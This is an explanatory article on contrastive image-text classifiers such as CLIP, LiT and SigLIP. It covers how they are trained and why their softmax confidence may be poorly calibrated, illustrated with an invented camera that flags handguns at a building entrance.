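# Contrastive image-text models such as LiT as classifiers, and how far their confidence can be trusted

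## What these models are and why their confidence matters

A contrastive image-text model is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. They are trained on captioned pictures to produce similar vectors for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for a picture and another picture's caption. A user can then type a list of classes in plain words and sort pictures into them without collecting labelled examples. OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. In November of that year, Google Research introduced locked-image tuning (LiT), which freezes an already trained image network and trains only a text network to match it (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *LiT*).

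Every answer comes with a percentage, which people who build recognition systems use to make decisions. They might set an alarm to go off above some level, or send everything below it to a human reviewer. Most published numbers measure how often the model picks the right class, which is a separate matter from whether the percentage can be trusted for these uses.

### Two towers and a typed list

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed set of outputs. Its developers first choose the classes, then collect labelled pictures of each and train a network whose last layer has one row of weights per class. The network turns a picture into a vector and multiplies it by each row to get one score per class, called a logit. It can't predict a class that has no row, and adding a class means collecting pictures of it and training again. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural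 Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), cites two large image models from the preceding years whose designs limited them to 1,000 and 18,291 classes.

A contrastive image-text model replaces those rows with text. Its image tower is a network that turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, which has between 512 and 1,024 numbers in OpenAI's CLIP models. Its text tower turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length, so one can compare a picture with a phrase directly. The usual measure, called the similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Google's CLIP counterpart, ALIGN, relates this to an ordinary classifier by describing the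 text encoder as generating the label weights. The user therefore sets the weights of the last layer by typing phrases.

A camera at a building entrance, for example, might be used to flag handguns. The operator supplies the labels "handgun", "power drill" and "umbrella". The drill is included because it resembles a handgun, with a grip, a trigger and a blunt nose, and tradespeople often carry drills through entrances. The text tower runs once on each label, and the operator stores the three embeddings. Each new picture then needs only one pass through the image tower and three cosine similarities between its embedding and the stored ones.

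Three cosines are not yet probabilities. The step between is the softmax, which ordinary classifiers use as well:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s \cdot \cos(x, t_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s \cdot \cos(x, t_j))}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the picture, $t_k$ the embedding of label $k$, $K$ the number of labels, and $s$ the logit scale, a single number learned in training. The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The model's answer is the label with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence.

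Suppose, as an invented example, that a picture has cosine similarities of 0.28 to "handgun", 0.25 to "power drill" and 0.15 to "umbrella". With a logit scale of 100, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues set for CLIP to keep training stable, the logits are 28, 25 and 15. The softmax then gives "handgun" 95%, "power drill" a little under 5%, and "umbrella" about two in a million, so a gap of 0.03 between two cosines becomes odds of twenty to one. With a scale of about 14, where CLIP's training started, the same similarities give "handgun" only 55%. The labels stay in the same order, but the confidence changes with the scale, which doesn't depend on the picture.

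That number also comes from a model trained on a rather different task. In CLIP's training, the softmax ran over the captions in a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the model had to match each picture to its caption and each caption to its picture. It was not trained to choose among three labels at an entrance. Its 95% might mean 95 right answers in 100 there, but there is no particular reason to expect that, so somebody has to check.

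Researchers call this zero-shot transfer, which means classifying with a new label list without training on labelled examples of that task. Zhai and colleagues explain that "zero" refers only to the examples used at the moment of transfer, and that the earlier training may well have included relevant labelled pictures. The image tower of their strongest model was trained on JFT-3B, a very large Google collection of labelled images. A good zero-shot score on handguns would therefore not show that the model can recognise things absent from its training.

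### From CLIP to SigLIP

The idea of learning to recognise things from the words around pictures is over twenty years old, but for most of that time it worked badly. Radford and colleagues cite a 2017 attempt that reached 11.5% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes. They trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet, and their best model reached 76.2%. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures on which ResNet-50 had trained. Radford and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over the 2017 attempt to scale.

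ALIGN appeared within weeks of CLIP. Jia and colleagues collected 1.8 billion images with their alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. They filtered this data only lightly, with less care than CLIP's, and some of the captions were file names. ALIGN reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as CLIP, which they took as evidence that enough data can make up for noise.

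Zhai and colleagues reasoned that web captions may be good for learning which words go with which sights, yet too imprecise for learning to represent images well. For LiT, they therefore used captions only to learn the matching, and took the image representation from a tower trained beforehand, mostly on cleaner data. LiT reached 85.2% on ImageNet. In *Locked-Image Tuning*, a post for a general audience, Steiner and Mustafa (2022) put the best result of models fine-tuned on labelled data at 90.94%, so LiT had closed more than half of the gap to fine-tuned models. (The post gives LiT 84.5%. The paper's later version gives 85.2%, after a fix to a bug in loading the image model, and both figures still circulate.) The post also has a simple example of zero-shot transfer, a classifier for wombats and jaguars made from just those two words.

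*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which drops the softmax over the batch and instead classifies each image-text pair as matching or not. This clearly improved accuracy for small batches, but the gain faded for large ones. With a frozen image tower, a variant called SigLiT reached 84.5% on ImageNet after two days of training on four of Google's TPUv4 chips. That figure excludes the earlier training of the image tower, which takes most of the compute. Even so, a small team can produce its own model of this family, so a buyer cannot assume that two products with similar descriptions share a text tower or a logit scale.

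### The family in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have mostly kept the two towers and added to the training. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combined SigLIP's objective with captioning, predicting hidden parts of an image, and selecting the training data. The training drew on 10 billion images and alt-texts in 109 languages, though nine tenths of the pairs came from English pages. Google DeepMind released the weights in four sizes, from 86 million parameters to a billion.

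The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 85.0% on ImageNet, between LiT's earlier figure of 84.5% and its corrected figure of 85.2%. Scores on this benchmark, the most quoted one, have therefore barely changed in four years, but SigLIP 2 improves on LiT in other ways. It doesn't need an image tower pre-trained on labelled images, as LiT does, and it scores 88.0% on ObjectNet, a test with everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, where LiT scored 82.5%.

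In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a contrastive model for images and video. Its largest version has two billion parameters, and they reported an average accuracy of 86.6% on ImageNet and several harder related datasets. They were surprised to find that features good for reading text, locating objects or judging depth were in the middle layers of the image tower and not at its output, so they added a further training step to bring those features to the end. A user who classifies images against a list of labels works with the core model's output embedding and does not get those features directly.

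Meta CLIP 2 is a CLIP model that also covers languages other than English. Earlier attempts at a multilingual CLIP performed worse than the original, according to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), and Meta's team blamed insufficient scale and the lack of a way to select data worldwide. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) supplied a selection method in *Meta CLIP 2*. They report that their model beat its English-only counterpart by 0.8% on zero-shot ImageNet, so adding languages no longer reduced accuracy in English. An operator can now reasonably try a label list in Spanish or Hindi, although accuracy in one language is poor evidence about the model's confidence in another.

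*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) calls contrastive training with two encoders the dominant paradigm for transferable visual representations, and describes a single encoder that extends SigLIP's recipe beyond still images to video and audio. Rivals to the contrastive approach include AIMv2, which learns by generating image patches and text. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares AIMv2 with contrastive models.

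Many of these image towers are now used inside models that generate text. Developers keep the image tower, discard the text tower, and train a small connecting network, the projector, to turn the image tower's vectors into input a language model can take. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 such models from 70 image encoders and three small language models, and tested each on 11 benchmarks. Encoders from the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families took the top places. A SigLIP 2 encoder was best with two of the language models, and a Meta CLIP 2 encoder was best with the third. OpenAI's CLIP encoder from 2021 still ranked 25th among the 210. All three language models had under two billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for large commercial systems. The evidence for those systems is thinner.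 *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) names Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL as open models that build on SigLIP's method, but only in passing.

Confidence works differently when the image tower is part of a model that generates text. A model that answers "yes, that is a handgun" has no label list, so it computes no cosine similarity to each label and no softmax over three classes. It may share an image tower with the entrance camera, and so make some of the same mistakes, but measurements of the camera's percentages do not apply to it.

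### Right, calibrated, and faced with something else

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. To check it for the entrance camera, collect the pictures to which the system gave its top label with about 95% confidence, and have people look at them. If about 95 in 100 of the labels are correct, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are, it is overconfident. (Expected calibration error condenses such gaps, over all levels of confidence, into one number.)

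Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in how far their confidence can be trusted. For example, each might get 900 of 1,000 test pictures right, one with 90% confidence on every picture and the other with 99%. An operator who trusted the second would plan for 10 errors and get 100. The first is perfectly calibrated on that test, but its confidence is the same for every picture, so the operator can't use it to find the 100 errors.

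A picture might instead show a hair dryer, which is not on the list. The softmax still divides 100% among "handgun", "power drill" and "umbrella", because the formula has no place for "none of these". Say the similarities are 0.22, 0.19 and 0.09, each 0.06 lower than for the earlier picture. The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, which have not changed, so the output is again "handgun" with 95%. The lower similarities were perhaps a sign that no label fitted well, but the output does not reflect this. A test set of only handguns, drills and umbrellas would not reveal this failure, however carefully the testers measured accuracy and calibration on it. They would also need pictures of objects that are not on the list, such as hair dryers.

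Unreliable confidence does little harm in photo search. A user who types "umbrella" gets a page of pictures ordered by similarity, and doubling the logit scale would not change that order. If a handbag appears among the results, the user can easily skip it.

At the entrance, the percentage determines whether an alarm sounds. If a false alarm does harm $F$ and a missed handgun does harm $M$, raising the alarm is the better choice whenever $p \cdot M > (1-p) \cdot F$, that is, whenever the probability $p$ of a handgun exceeds $F/(F+M)$. An operator who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 5%. If the alarm sends armed police towards a visitor, $F$ is much larger and the operator will want a higher threshold. Both calculations assume that $p$ matches the real rate of handguns among such pictures. If only 70% of the pictures marked 95% "handgun" show one,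 then 30 in 100 of those alarms are false where the operator planned for 5, and the extra 25 are people with harmless objects such as drills or hair dryers. The percentage can also be too low. If a half-hidden pistol gets 2% where the real rate for such pictures is 10%, it stays below the 5% threshold, so no alarm sounds and nobody looks at the picture.

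## How LiT and related models are trained

The entrance camera's percentages depend on where the two towers place pictures and phrases, and on the logit scale. Training sets these by matching batches of pictures to their captions several hundred thousand times. LiT is trained the same way as CLIP, except that its image tower is already trained and stays fixed. This takes less computation and often gives a better classifier, but the image tower can't learn anything it missed in its earlier training.

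### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of N captioned pictures. The image tower turns the pictures into N embeddings, and the text tower turns the captions into another N. The program scales every embedding to length 1, so that the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity. It then computes the similarity of every picture with every caption, which gives a table with a row for each picture and a column for each caption. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and every other cell combines a picture with another picture's caption. CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs gives a table of over a billion cells.

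An invented batch of three might look like this early in training:

| | "cordless drill on a workbench" | "red umbrella in the rain" | "pistol in a museum case" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the drill | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Photo of the umbrella | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Photo of the pistol | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The program multiplies every cell by the logit scale and applies a softmax along each row, which gives each picture a probability for every caption in the batch. At CLIP's starting scale of about 14, the pistol photo gets 59% for its own caption, 38% for the drill caption and 3% for the umbrella caption. A second softmax runs down each column and gives each caption a probability for every picture. The loss averages the two directions:

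$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,x_j\cdot t_i}}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $t_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $s$ is the logit scale. A true pair with a probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss, one with 59% adds 0.53, and one with 1% adds 4.6. The program then changes the towers' weights slightly to lower the loss. This pushes a picture away from each wrong caption in proportion to the probability that caption received, so the pistol photo is pushed away from the drill caption more than ten times as hard as from the umbrella caption.

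Before training networks to match pictures with texts, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to predict each picture's caption word for word. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Switching from word prediction to matching made learning another four times as efficient. The researchers attribute this to the variety of texts that can accompany the same picture, which makes predicting the exact words harder than picking the right text out of a batch.

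### How the logit scale is learned

The program adjusts the logit scale in the same way as the weights. For one picture, the row part of the loss changes with $s$ as follows, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that picture $i$ currently gives to caption $j$:

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{ij}\,(x_i\cdot t_j) \;-\; x_i\cdot t_i$$

The sum is the average similarity of the captions to the picture, weighted by their probabilities. When the true caption's similarity is above that average, a larger scale lowers the loss, so training raises $s$. Training lowers $s$ when the average is above the true caption's similarity, which can happen if a wrong caption is the most similar to the picture. Over many batches, $s$ tends to settle where these increases and decreases balance, unless it reaches a ceiling first. In CLIP, training adjusts the logarithm of $s$, which keeps $s$ positive.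 Radford and colleagues made the scale learnable to avoid tuning it by hand.

Learning the scale during training fits the model's confidence to its success rate, but only for picking which of 32,768 web captions came with a picture. With fewer captions, or captions that are easier to tell apart, training would settle on a different scale. The same scale also applies to all pictures, so adjusting it to correct overconfidence about handguns would change the confidence about umbrellas too.

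If every true pair already scores higher than every wrong one, increasing $s$ always lowers the loss, so no finite value of $s$ minimizes it. CLIP limits $s$ to at most 100.

### Why a larger batch is harder

Larger batches are more likely to contain hard negatives, which are captions that nearly fit an image but belong to a different one. Suppose one web caption in 10,000 mentions a power drill. A pistol photo would be compared with a drill caption about once in 40 batches of 256, but about three times per batch of 32,768 on average. Most other captions in either batch describe things like kitchens, football matches and holidays, which a model can reject even if it can't tell a pistol from a drill.

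In the LiT paper, Zhai and colleagues compared two ways of computing the loss. Large batches are spread over many processors, and each processor can compare its pictures either with only its own captions or with the captions on all processors. Comparing across all processors gave clearly better models, and accuracy kept rising with batch size. But in the later SigLIP paper, Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million pairs with a frozen image tower and found that accuracy levelled off at around 32,000 pairs, with only a minor gain beyond that.

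Larger batches also contain more captions that are treated as wrong for a picture but actually fit it. The loss assumes that a caption fits only its own picture, an assumption the SigLIP paper describes as usually noisy and imperfect. If two pistol photos are in the same batch, training pushes each away from the other's caption. Some captions hardly describe anything. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from its own data, such as "click to enlarge" and "Certified pre-owned 2018". The first would fit thousands of pictures equally well, so training can't teach a model which one it came from.

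### Judging each pair alone

SigLIP keeps the table of similarities but drops the competition within rows and columns. Each cell gets its own yes-or-no question, whether this picture and this caption belong together:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(s\,x_i\cdot t_j + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a bias, a second number that the program learns along with the scale. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign for $b$. Its pseudocode has the form given here, which is the one that fits the starting values.)

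The bias is needed because almost every cell is a wrong pair. A batch of 16,384 has 16,384 true pairs and about 268 million wrong ones. At the start the similarities are close to zero, so without a bias every cell would get a probability of about 50%, and the first training steps would mostly lower the probabilities of wrong pairs. Zhai and colleagues start the scale at 10 and the bias at −10, which gives every pair a probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 16,384. In a test with batches of about 8,000, these starting values gave 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.7% when the bias started at zero. The difference was much larger when the scale started at 1, with 61.0% for a starting bias of −10 and 53.7% for zero.

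Judging each pair separately simplifies the computation, because a softmax probability depends on the whole row of the table, while a sigmoid probability depends on just one cell. Each processor can therefore work through the table in small blocks. Four of Google's TPUv4 chips could fit a batch of 4,096 for a base-size SigLIP model, but only 2,048 for the corresponding CLIP model. Zhai and colleagues also deliberately corrupted part of their training data, for example by replacing captions with random text or shuffling them between pictures. Models trained with the sigmoid loss continued to outperform those trained with the softmax loss as the corruption increased.

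For a user who cares about confidence, the main change is that the absolute level of the similarities now matters. The hair dryer at the entrance had similarities 0.06 lower than the handgun's for every label, but the softmax over labels gave 95% for both. With a sigmoid and an invented scale of 100 and bias of −27, a similarity of 0.28 gives 73% and one of 0.22 gives 0.7%. A model of this kind could in principle give every label on the list a low percentage.

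However, a further experiment in the SigLIP paper shows that the learned bias depends on the wrong pairs in the training batches. Because each pair has its own term in the loss, Zhai and colleagues could leave out chosen wrong pairs. Keeping only the easiest ones did not work at all, while keeping only the hardest ones almost preserved the accuracy, so most of what a model learns from wrong pairs comes from those that nearly match. As they kept fewer wrong pairs, the learned bias and the logits rose overall. The 0.7% that an operator might read as the chance that the hair dryer is a handgun therefore partly reflects how many wrong captions each picture was paired with in training.

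### Locked, unlocked or from scratch

With either loss, a developer who already has a good image model can lock its weights, keep training it on the captions, or train a new one from scratch. In the LiT paper, Zhai and colleagues compared these options on their collection of 4 billion image-text pairs, each time with a text tower that started from random weights. Accuracy on ImageNet was 70.1% with the image tower locked, 57.2% with the same tower unlocked, and 50.6% with an image tower trained from scratch. The order was the same on their other three tests, including one of cat and dog breeds, where the scores were 88.1%, 74.8% and 70.3%.

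These results come from fairly short training. The default schedule in the LiT paper shows a model about 900 million pairs, under a quarter of the collection, while CLIP saw 12.8 billion in its training. A short schedule most hurts a tower that starts from random weights. The locked tower had already learned from a large labelled collection, which the count of pairs leaves out. The results are good evidence that locking helps when a strong image model is available and training on captions is limited, but weaker evidence that it would still do better after ten times as much training.

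Zhai and colleagues checked more combinations on a smaller public set of 15 million images, training each for many lengths of time. Locking the image tower was almost always best for classification. Starting the text tower from a pre-trained language model helped only a little, and locking the text tower worked badly. For retrieval (finding the picture that belongs to a caption, or the reverse), locking had no clear advantage, and with very long training the unlocked towers sometimes overtook the locked ones.

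A locked tower also saves computing. It always gives the same embedding for the same picture, so the program can compute the embeddings once and store them, as long as it doesn't crop or alter the pictures at random during training. With their largest image tower and a base-size text tower, Zhai and colleagues measured 2,409 images per second on each processor core when the embeddings were already stored, and 17 when they were not. Computing the embeddings for storage was just as slow, so the saving comes from reusing them in later passes or other experiments. Training several text towers on one image tower therefore takes relatively little computing. Two products built on the same image tower might share all their visual weaknesses and still give different percentages.

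### A worse loss and a better model

Locking the image tower gave a substantially worse loss on the captions used for tuning, but a substantially better loss on other data, such as the captions of COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. Zhai and colleagues also tested how useful the image embeddings were in general by training simple classifiers on them with a few labelled examples per class. These classifiers did worse when the image tower had been tuned on captions.

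Anyone who picked between these models by their training loss would therefore pick the wrong one. The usual precaution of measuring the loss on data set aside from training would probably not help. *Three Towers* (Kossen, Collier and colleagues, 2023) found the same loss on training captions and on captions set aside, because the runs ended before the models had seen any pair twice. The unlocked tower has adapted to one kind of data rather than memorised particular pairs, and the captions set aside are of that same kind. Only pictures and texts from another source can reveal this, which for the entrance camera means pictures from the entrance.

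Training losses are also hard to compare between models. A model that guesses at random among N captions has a softmax loss of $\ln N$, which is 6.9 for a batch of 1,024 and 10.4 for one of 32,768. A supplier could therefore report a lower loss by using smaller batches. Sigmoid losses are on a different scale from softmax losses.

Later work suggests that the damage from unlocking depends partly on the settings. In the SigLIP paper, Zhai and colleagues report the same loss of quality when an image tower keeps learning. They suspected weight decay, a standard setting that continually shrinks a network's weights towards zero. When they switched it off for the pre-trained image tower, they got good accuracy and stable training. An unlocked tower is therefore not a defect in itself, but the loss on other data still needs checking.

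### What the frozen tower brings with it

A text tower can only be trained to match information already in the image embeddings. Zhai and colleagues showed how much this matters by applying LiT to five image models with the same architecture but different pre-training. Two of them, MoCo-v3 and DINO, had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. The other three had learned from labelled pictures, one each from ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (a much broader set) and Places (a large set labelled by type of location). The text towers all learned from the same 15 million images.

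| Pre-training of the image model | ImageNet accuracy when fine-tuned on its labels | ImageNet accuracy with LiT, zero-shot | Right caption ranked first on COCO, with LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, ImageNet pictures, no labels | 76.7% | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| DINO, ImageNet pictures, no labels | 78.2% | 55.5% | 33.4% |
| ImageNet-21k with labels | 77.4% | 55.9% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet with labels | 77.7% | 64.3% | 25.4% |
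| Places with labels | not given | 28.5% | 25.1% |

The model trained on ImageNet labels is more than 8 points ahead of the others on ImageNet, but second worst at finding captions for everyday scenes. Someone comparing only ImageNet scores would choose it. The MoCo-v3 and DINO models were trained on pictures from the same collection and did much better on the captions, which suggests that the weakness came more from training on 1,000 labels than from the pictures. Training on Places prepares a model poorly for recognising objects.

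A buyer can test whether a frozen image tower can tell handguns from drills before looking at any text tower. The typed labels only supply the weights of a linear classifier, so if a linear classifier trained on plenty of labelled pictures can't separate the two in the image tower's embeddings, no wording of the labels will either.

Kossen and colleagues built LiT on a public image model trained on ImageNet-21k, whose labels include hundreds of bird species but no car brands. With ten labelled examples per class, a classifier on LiT's embeddings got 83.4% on bird species and 41.9% on car models. With an image tower trained from scratch on web captions, the scores were 53.4% and 81.5%. On satellite and aerial images, zero-shot accuracy was 29.0% for LiT and 58.0% for the model trained from scratch. Averaged over 23 classification tests, the two were practically equal, at 68.3% and 68.4%, despite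 differences of 30 to 40 points in both directions on individual tests.

### A third tower

Their own method is designed to use the pre-trained model without depending on it so heavily. It has an ordinary image tower and text tower, both trained from scratch, and a third tower that holds the frozen image model. The loss is the average of three two-way softmax losses: between the image and text towers, between the image and third towers, and between the text and third towers. Small trainable linear layers map between the towers' outputs, and all three losses share one temperature. The developer discards the third tower after training, so the finished model needs no more compute to run than a CLIP or LiT model of the same size. Training does take more compute than LiT.

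With the ImageNet-21k model as the frozen part, this raised the average across the 23 classification tests to 71.4%. It reached 84.9% on cars, slightly above training from scratch, but only 65.0% on birds, far below LiT. The birds result was low because the frozen model was unusually good at birds and the new image tower learned only part of that ability.

Kossen and colleagues then deliberately worsened the pre-training by using an image model trained on Places365, a set of pictures labelled by location. Averaged over retrieval and classification, LiT scored 29.4%, training from scratch 47.5%, and three towers 49.3%. The full results in *Three Towers* cover 27 tests, and LiT beat training from scratch only on scene recognition, with 60.6% against 55.1%. A supplier of a scene recogniser could honestly quote that figure, but it would not measure how well the model recognises handguns.

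In another test, the frozen image model was adequate but too small. LiT had to use it as its image tower, while the other two methods could train a larger one. LiT averaged 61.7%, compared with 66.4% for training from scratch and 69.8% for three towers. Part of this gap comes from the larger image tower, which also takes more compute to run. The test is still realistic, because a team that relies on published image models can only choose from the sizes that exist.

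LiT still works well when the image model is broad enough. *Three Towers* reports that LiT, with a frozen tower trained on Google's JFT-3B, scored 77.4% on the 23 classification tests, ahead of three towers at 72.4% and training from scratch at 68.4%. Accuracy on cars, with ten examples per class, rose from 41.9% to 92.9%. Three towers remained better at retrieval, and both it and training from scratch gained more than LiT from larger models and longer training. JFT-3B is not public, so an outside team that builds on a public image model can't assume it will match LiT's best published results.

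### Text towers for DINOv2 and DINOv3

Recent models in the LiT line mostly start from image models trained without labels. Meta's DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 were trained on images alone, so they have no connection to words. Jose and colleagues added a text tower to DINOv2 with a method called dino.txt. They froze the image model and trained the text tower from scratch with CLIP's loss, which took only 50,000 steps.

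"DINOv2 Meets Text" reports that plain LiT did poorly on retrieval and on segmentation, which means labelling every region of a picture. It offers two reasons: the loss only compares whole pictures with whole captions, and a frozen image tower can't adapt to the kind of pictures that come with web captions. The paper therefore adds two small trainable blocks on top of the frozen image model. It also builds the image embedding from two parts, the model's summary of the whole picture and the average of its vectors for the individual patches, so that the patch vectors are also trained to match words. The training data is balanced by what the pictures show as well as by what the captions mention.

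*DINOv3* (2025) uses the same recipe, again with two trainable layers on a frozen image model. *dinov3.seg* (2026) uses the resulting model to segment pictures into regions that the user names, and *DINO Soars* (2026) applies it to satellite and aerial images. Some newer systems also freeze the text encoder. *TDDN* (2026) connects a frozen DINOv3 to RoBERTa, a frozen language model, through trainable attention layers on both sides. *DINOde* (2026) trains only a projector on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder, and reports that this works with several image models besides DINOv3.

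"Frozen" can therefore mean several things in a product description. If trainable layers have been added on top, the image embedding differs from the one originally tested, so the original results no longer apply exactly. Training without labels also makes gaps harder to find. Kossen and colleagues could explain the failure on cars by checking the label list of ImageNet-21k. DINOv3 has no such list, so an operator has to test whether it can tell a handgun from a drill using pictures of both.

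### What the losses leave out

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, worked out which arrangements of embeddings bring these losses to their minimum when the program can also adjust the scale and the bias. For the sigmoid loss, the condition is that every true pair is at least as similar as every wrong pair:

$$\min_i \; x_i\cdot t_i \;\ge\; \max_{i\ne j}\; x_i\cdot t_j$$

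A single threshold then separates true pairs from wrong ones for all pictures. With the softmax loss, taken from pictures to captions, each picture may have its own threshold. In both cases, the size of the similarity gap between true and wrong pairs hardly matters. If all true pairs had a similarity of 0.31 and all wrong pairs 0.29, the loss could still approach zero, because the scale can grow until the small gap produces near-certain probabilities. The proof assumes towers that can place every embedding anywhere. Real towers can't, but the condition nearly holds for a published SigLIP model on ImageNet.

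Real training stops before that point, and there the softmax loss favours probabilities that match how often captions are right. A model that gives 95% to captions that are right 70% of the time has a higher loss than one that gives them 70%. But these probabilities are about web captions, and training includes neither the entrance camera's pictures nor the rate at which visitors carry guns. Kossen and colleagues call matching a batch and assigning labels "quite distinct tasks", and were surprised at how well the temperature learned from matching worked for labelling in their tests.

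Every picture in a training step also has its own caption in the batch. With the softmax loss, the right caption is therefore always among the options, so the model is never trained to reject them all. The sigmoid loss does train it to reject captions, hundreds of millions of times in a single large batch, but it judges each caption separately, and every picture still has one that the model should accept. Neither loss includes a case like the hair dryer at the entrance, where no label fits.

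## How a label list becomes probabilities

Training produces an image encoder, a text encoder and a logit scale. To use the model as a classifier, the user must also choose a list of classes, the wording for each class, and a rule for turning image-text similarities into percentages. These choices can change the percentages as much as a different image would. The usual rule is the softmax, which gives each label a percentage based on how similar it is to the image compared with the other labels on the list. The percentages don't account for how common each class is where the images are taken.

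### From class names to stored vectors

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Write a name for each class.
2. Put each name into one or more prompt templates, which are sentences with a gap for the name, such as "A photo of a {label}."
3. Run the text tower on every sentence and average the embeddings that belong to the same class.
4. Run the image tower on the picture and compute its cosine similarity with each class's average.
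5. Multiply the similarities by the logit scale.
6. Apply the softmax.

Class names need care. The makers of most image datasets needed only a number for each class, and Radford and colleagues found that many of the accompanying names were haphazard. Some names are also ambiguous. ImageNet has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird, and in a dataset of pets "boxer" means a breed of dog, though the word alone could also mean an athlete. Single words are also unusual input for the text tower, since most of the captions it learned from were sentences.

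A template helps with both problems. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare names. Templates can also describe the task. Radford and colleagues added "a type of pet" for pet breeds, used "a satellite photo of a {label}" for satellite images, and put quotation marks around words or numbers that the model had to read in a picture.

They got a larger gain by using many templates at once, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". For ImageNet they used 80, so the text tower embeds 80,000 sentences for the 1,000 classes, and the program averages the 80 embeddings for each class. This added another 3.5 points of accuracy. Over 36 datasets, templates and averaging together improved accuracy by almost 5 points, about as much as using four times the computing power with bare class names. Zhai and colleagues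 used the same ImageNet class names and the same 80 templates for LiT, so wording doesn't explain LiT's lead over CLIP on that test.

Averaging a label's template embeddings also raises its similarity to a picture. The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and computing a cosine scales it back up to length 1. Suppose two templates give embeddings with a cosine of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.26 to a picture. Their average then has a similarity of 0.274. With a logit scale of 100, the extra 0.014 multiplies the label's odds by four. If all labels use the same templates, their similarities rise by similar amounts, which mostly cancel out. But an operator who writes ten sentences for "handgun" and one for "power drill" biases the result towards "handgun".

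### How much the wording matters

The gain from good wording varies widely between tasks. In the LiT paper, Zhai and colleagues tried different templates, class names and ways of preparing the images on 800 labelled examples from each of the 19 tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which includes satellite and medical images. They then ran the best combination for each task on its test set. Compared with a few standard templates, "a retinal image with {label}" gained 9.7 points on retinal images, "an aerial view of {label}" gained 4.7 points on aerial images, and "a type of pet {label}" gained only 1.0 point on pet breeds.

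Good wording in this sense need not be a good definition. For satellite images of land use, Zhai and colleagues gave most classes several names and combined them with a longer list of templates, which gained 6.7 points. Among the names, "farmland" and "farms" appear under both annual crops and pasture, so someone who read them as a definition of the classifier's "pasture" class could be misled.

Changing the wording barely helped on some tasks. The extra templates added at most 0.2 points on counting objects and at most 0.1 on judging an object's rotation, and accuracy on the group of tasks that test such abilities stayed close to chance. The softmax still produces percentages for these labels, so an operator who types "one handgun" and "two handguns" will get a confident answer whenever the two similarities differ by a few hundredths.

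Zhai and colleagues concede that using 800 labelled pictures to choose the wording is arguably not zero-shot transfer. Radford and colleagues similarly admit that they guided CLIP's development by repeatedly checking results on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples. An operator without labelled pictures from the entrance can copy the published templates, but can't find out which wording works best there.

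### One picture and three labels

Suppose the operator of the entrance camera has replaced "umbrella" with "hair dryer", and a new picture has these invented similarities: 0.28 to "handgun", 0.25 to "power drill" and 0.22 to "hair dryer". With a logit scale of 100, the logits are 28, 25 and 22. Only their differences matter, so one can subtract 28 from each before taking exponentials:

$$e^{0}=1,\qquad e^{-3}=0.0498,\qquad e^{-6}=0.0025$$

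These add up to 1.0523. Dividing each by the sum gives 95.0% for "handgun", 4.7% for "power drill" and 0.2% for "hair dryer". With a logit scale of 10, the same similarities give 44%, 32% and 24%.

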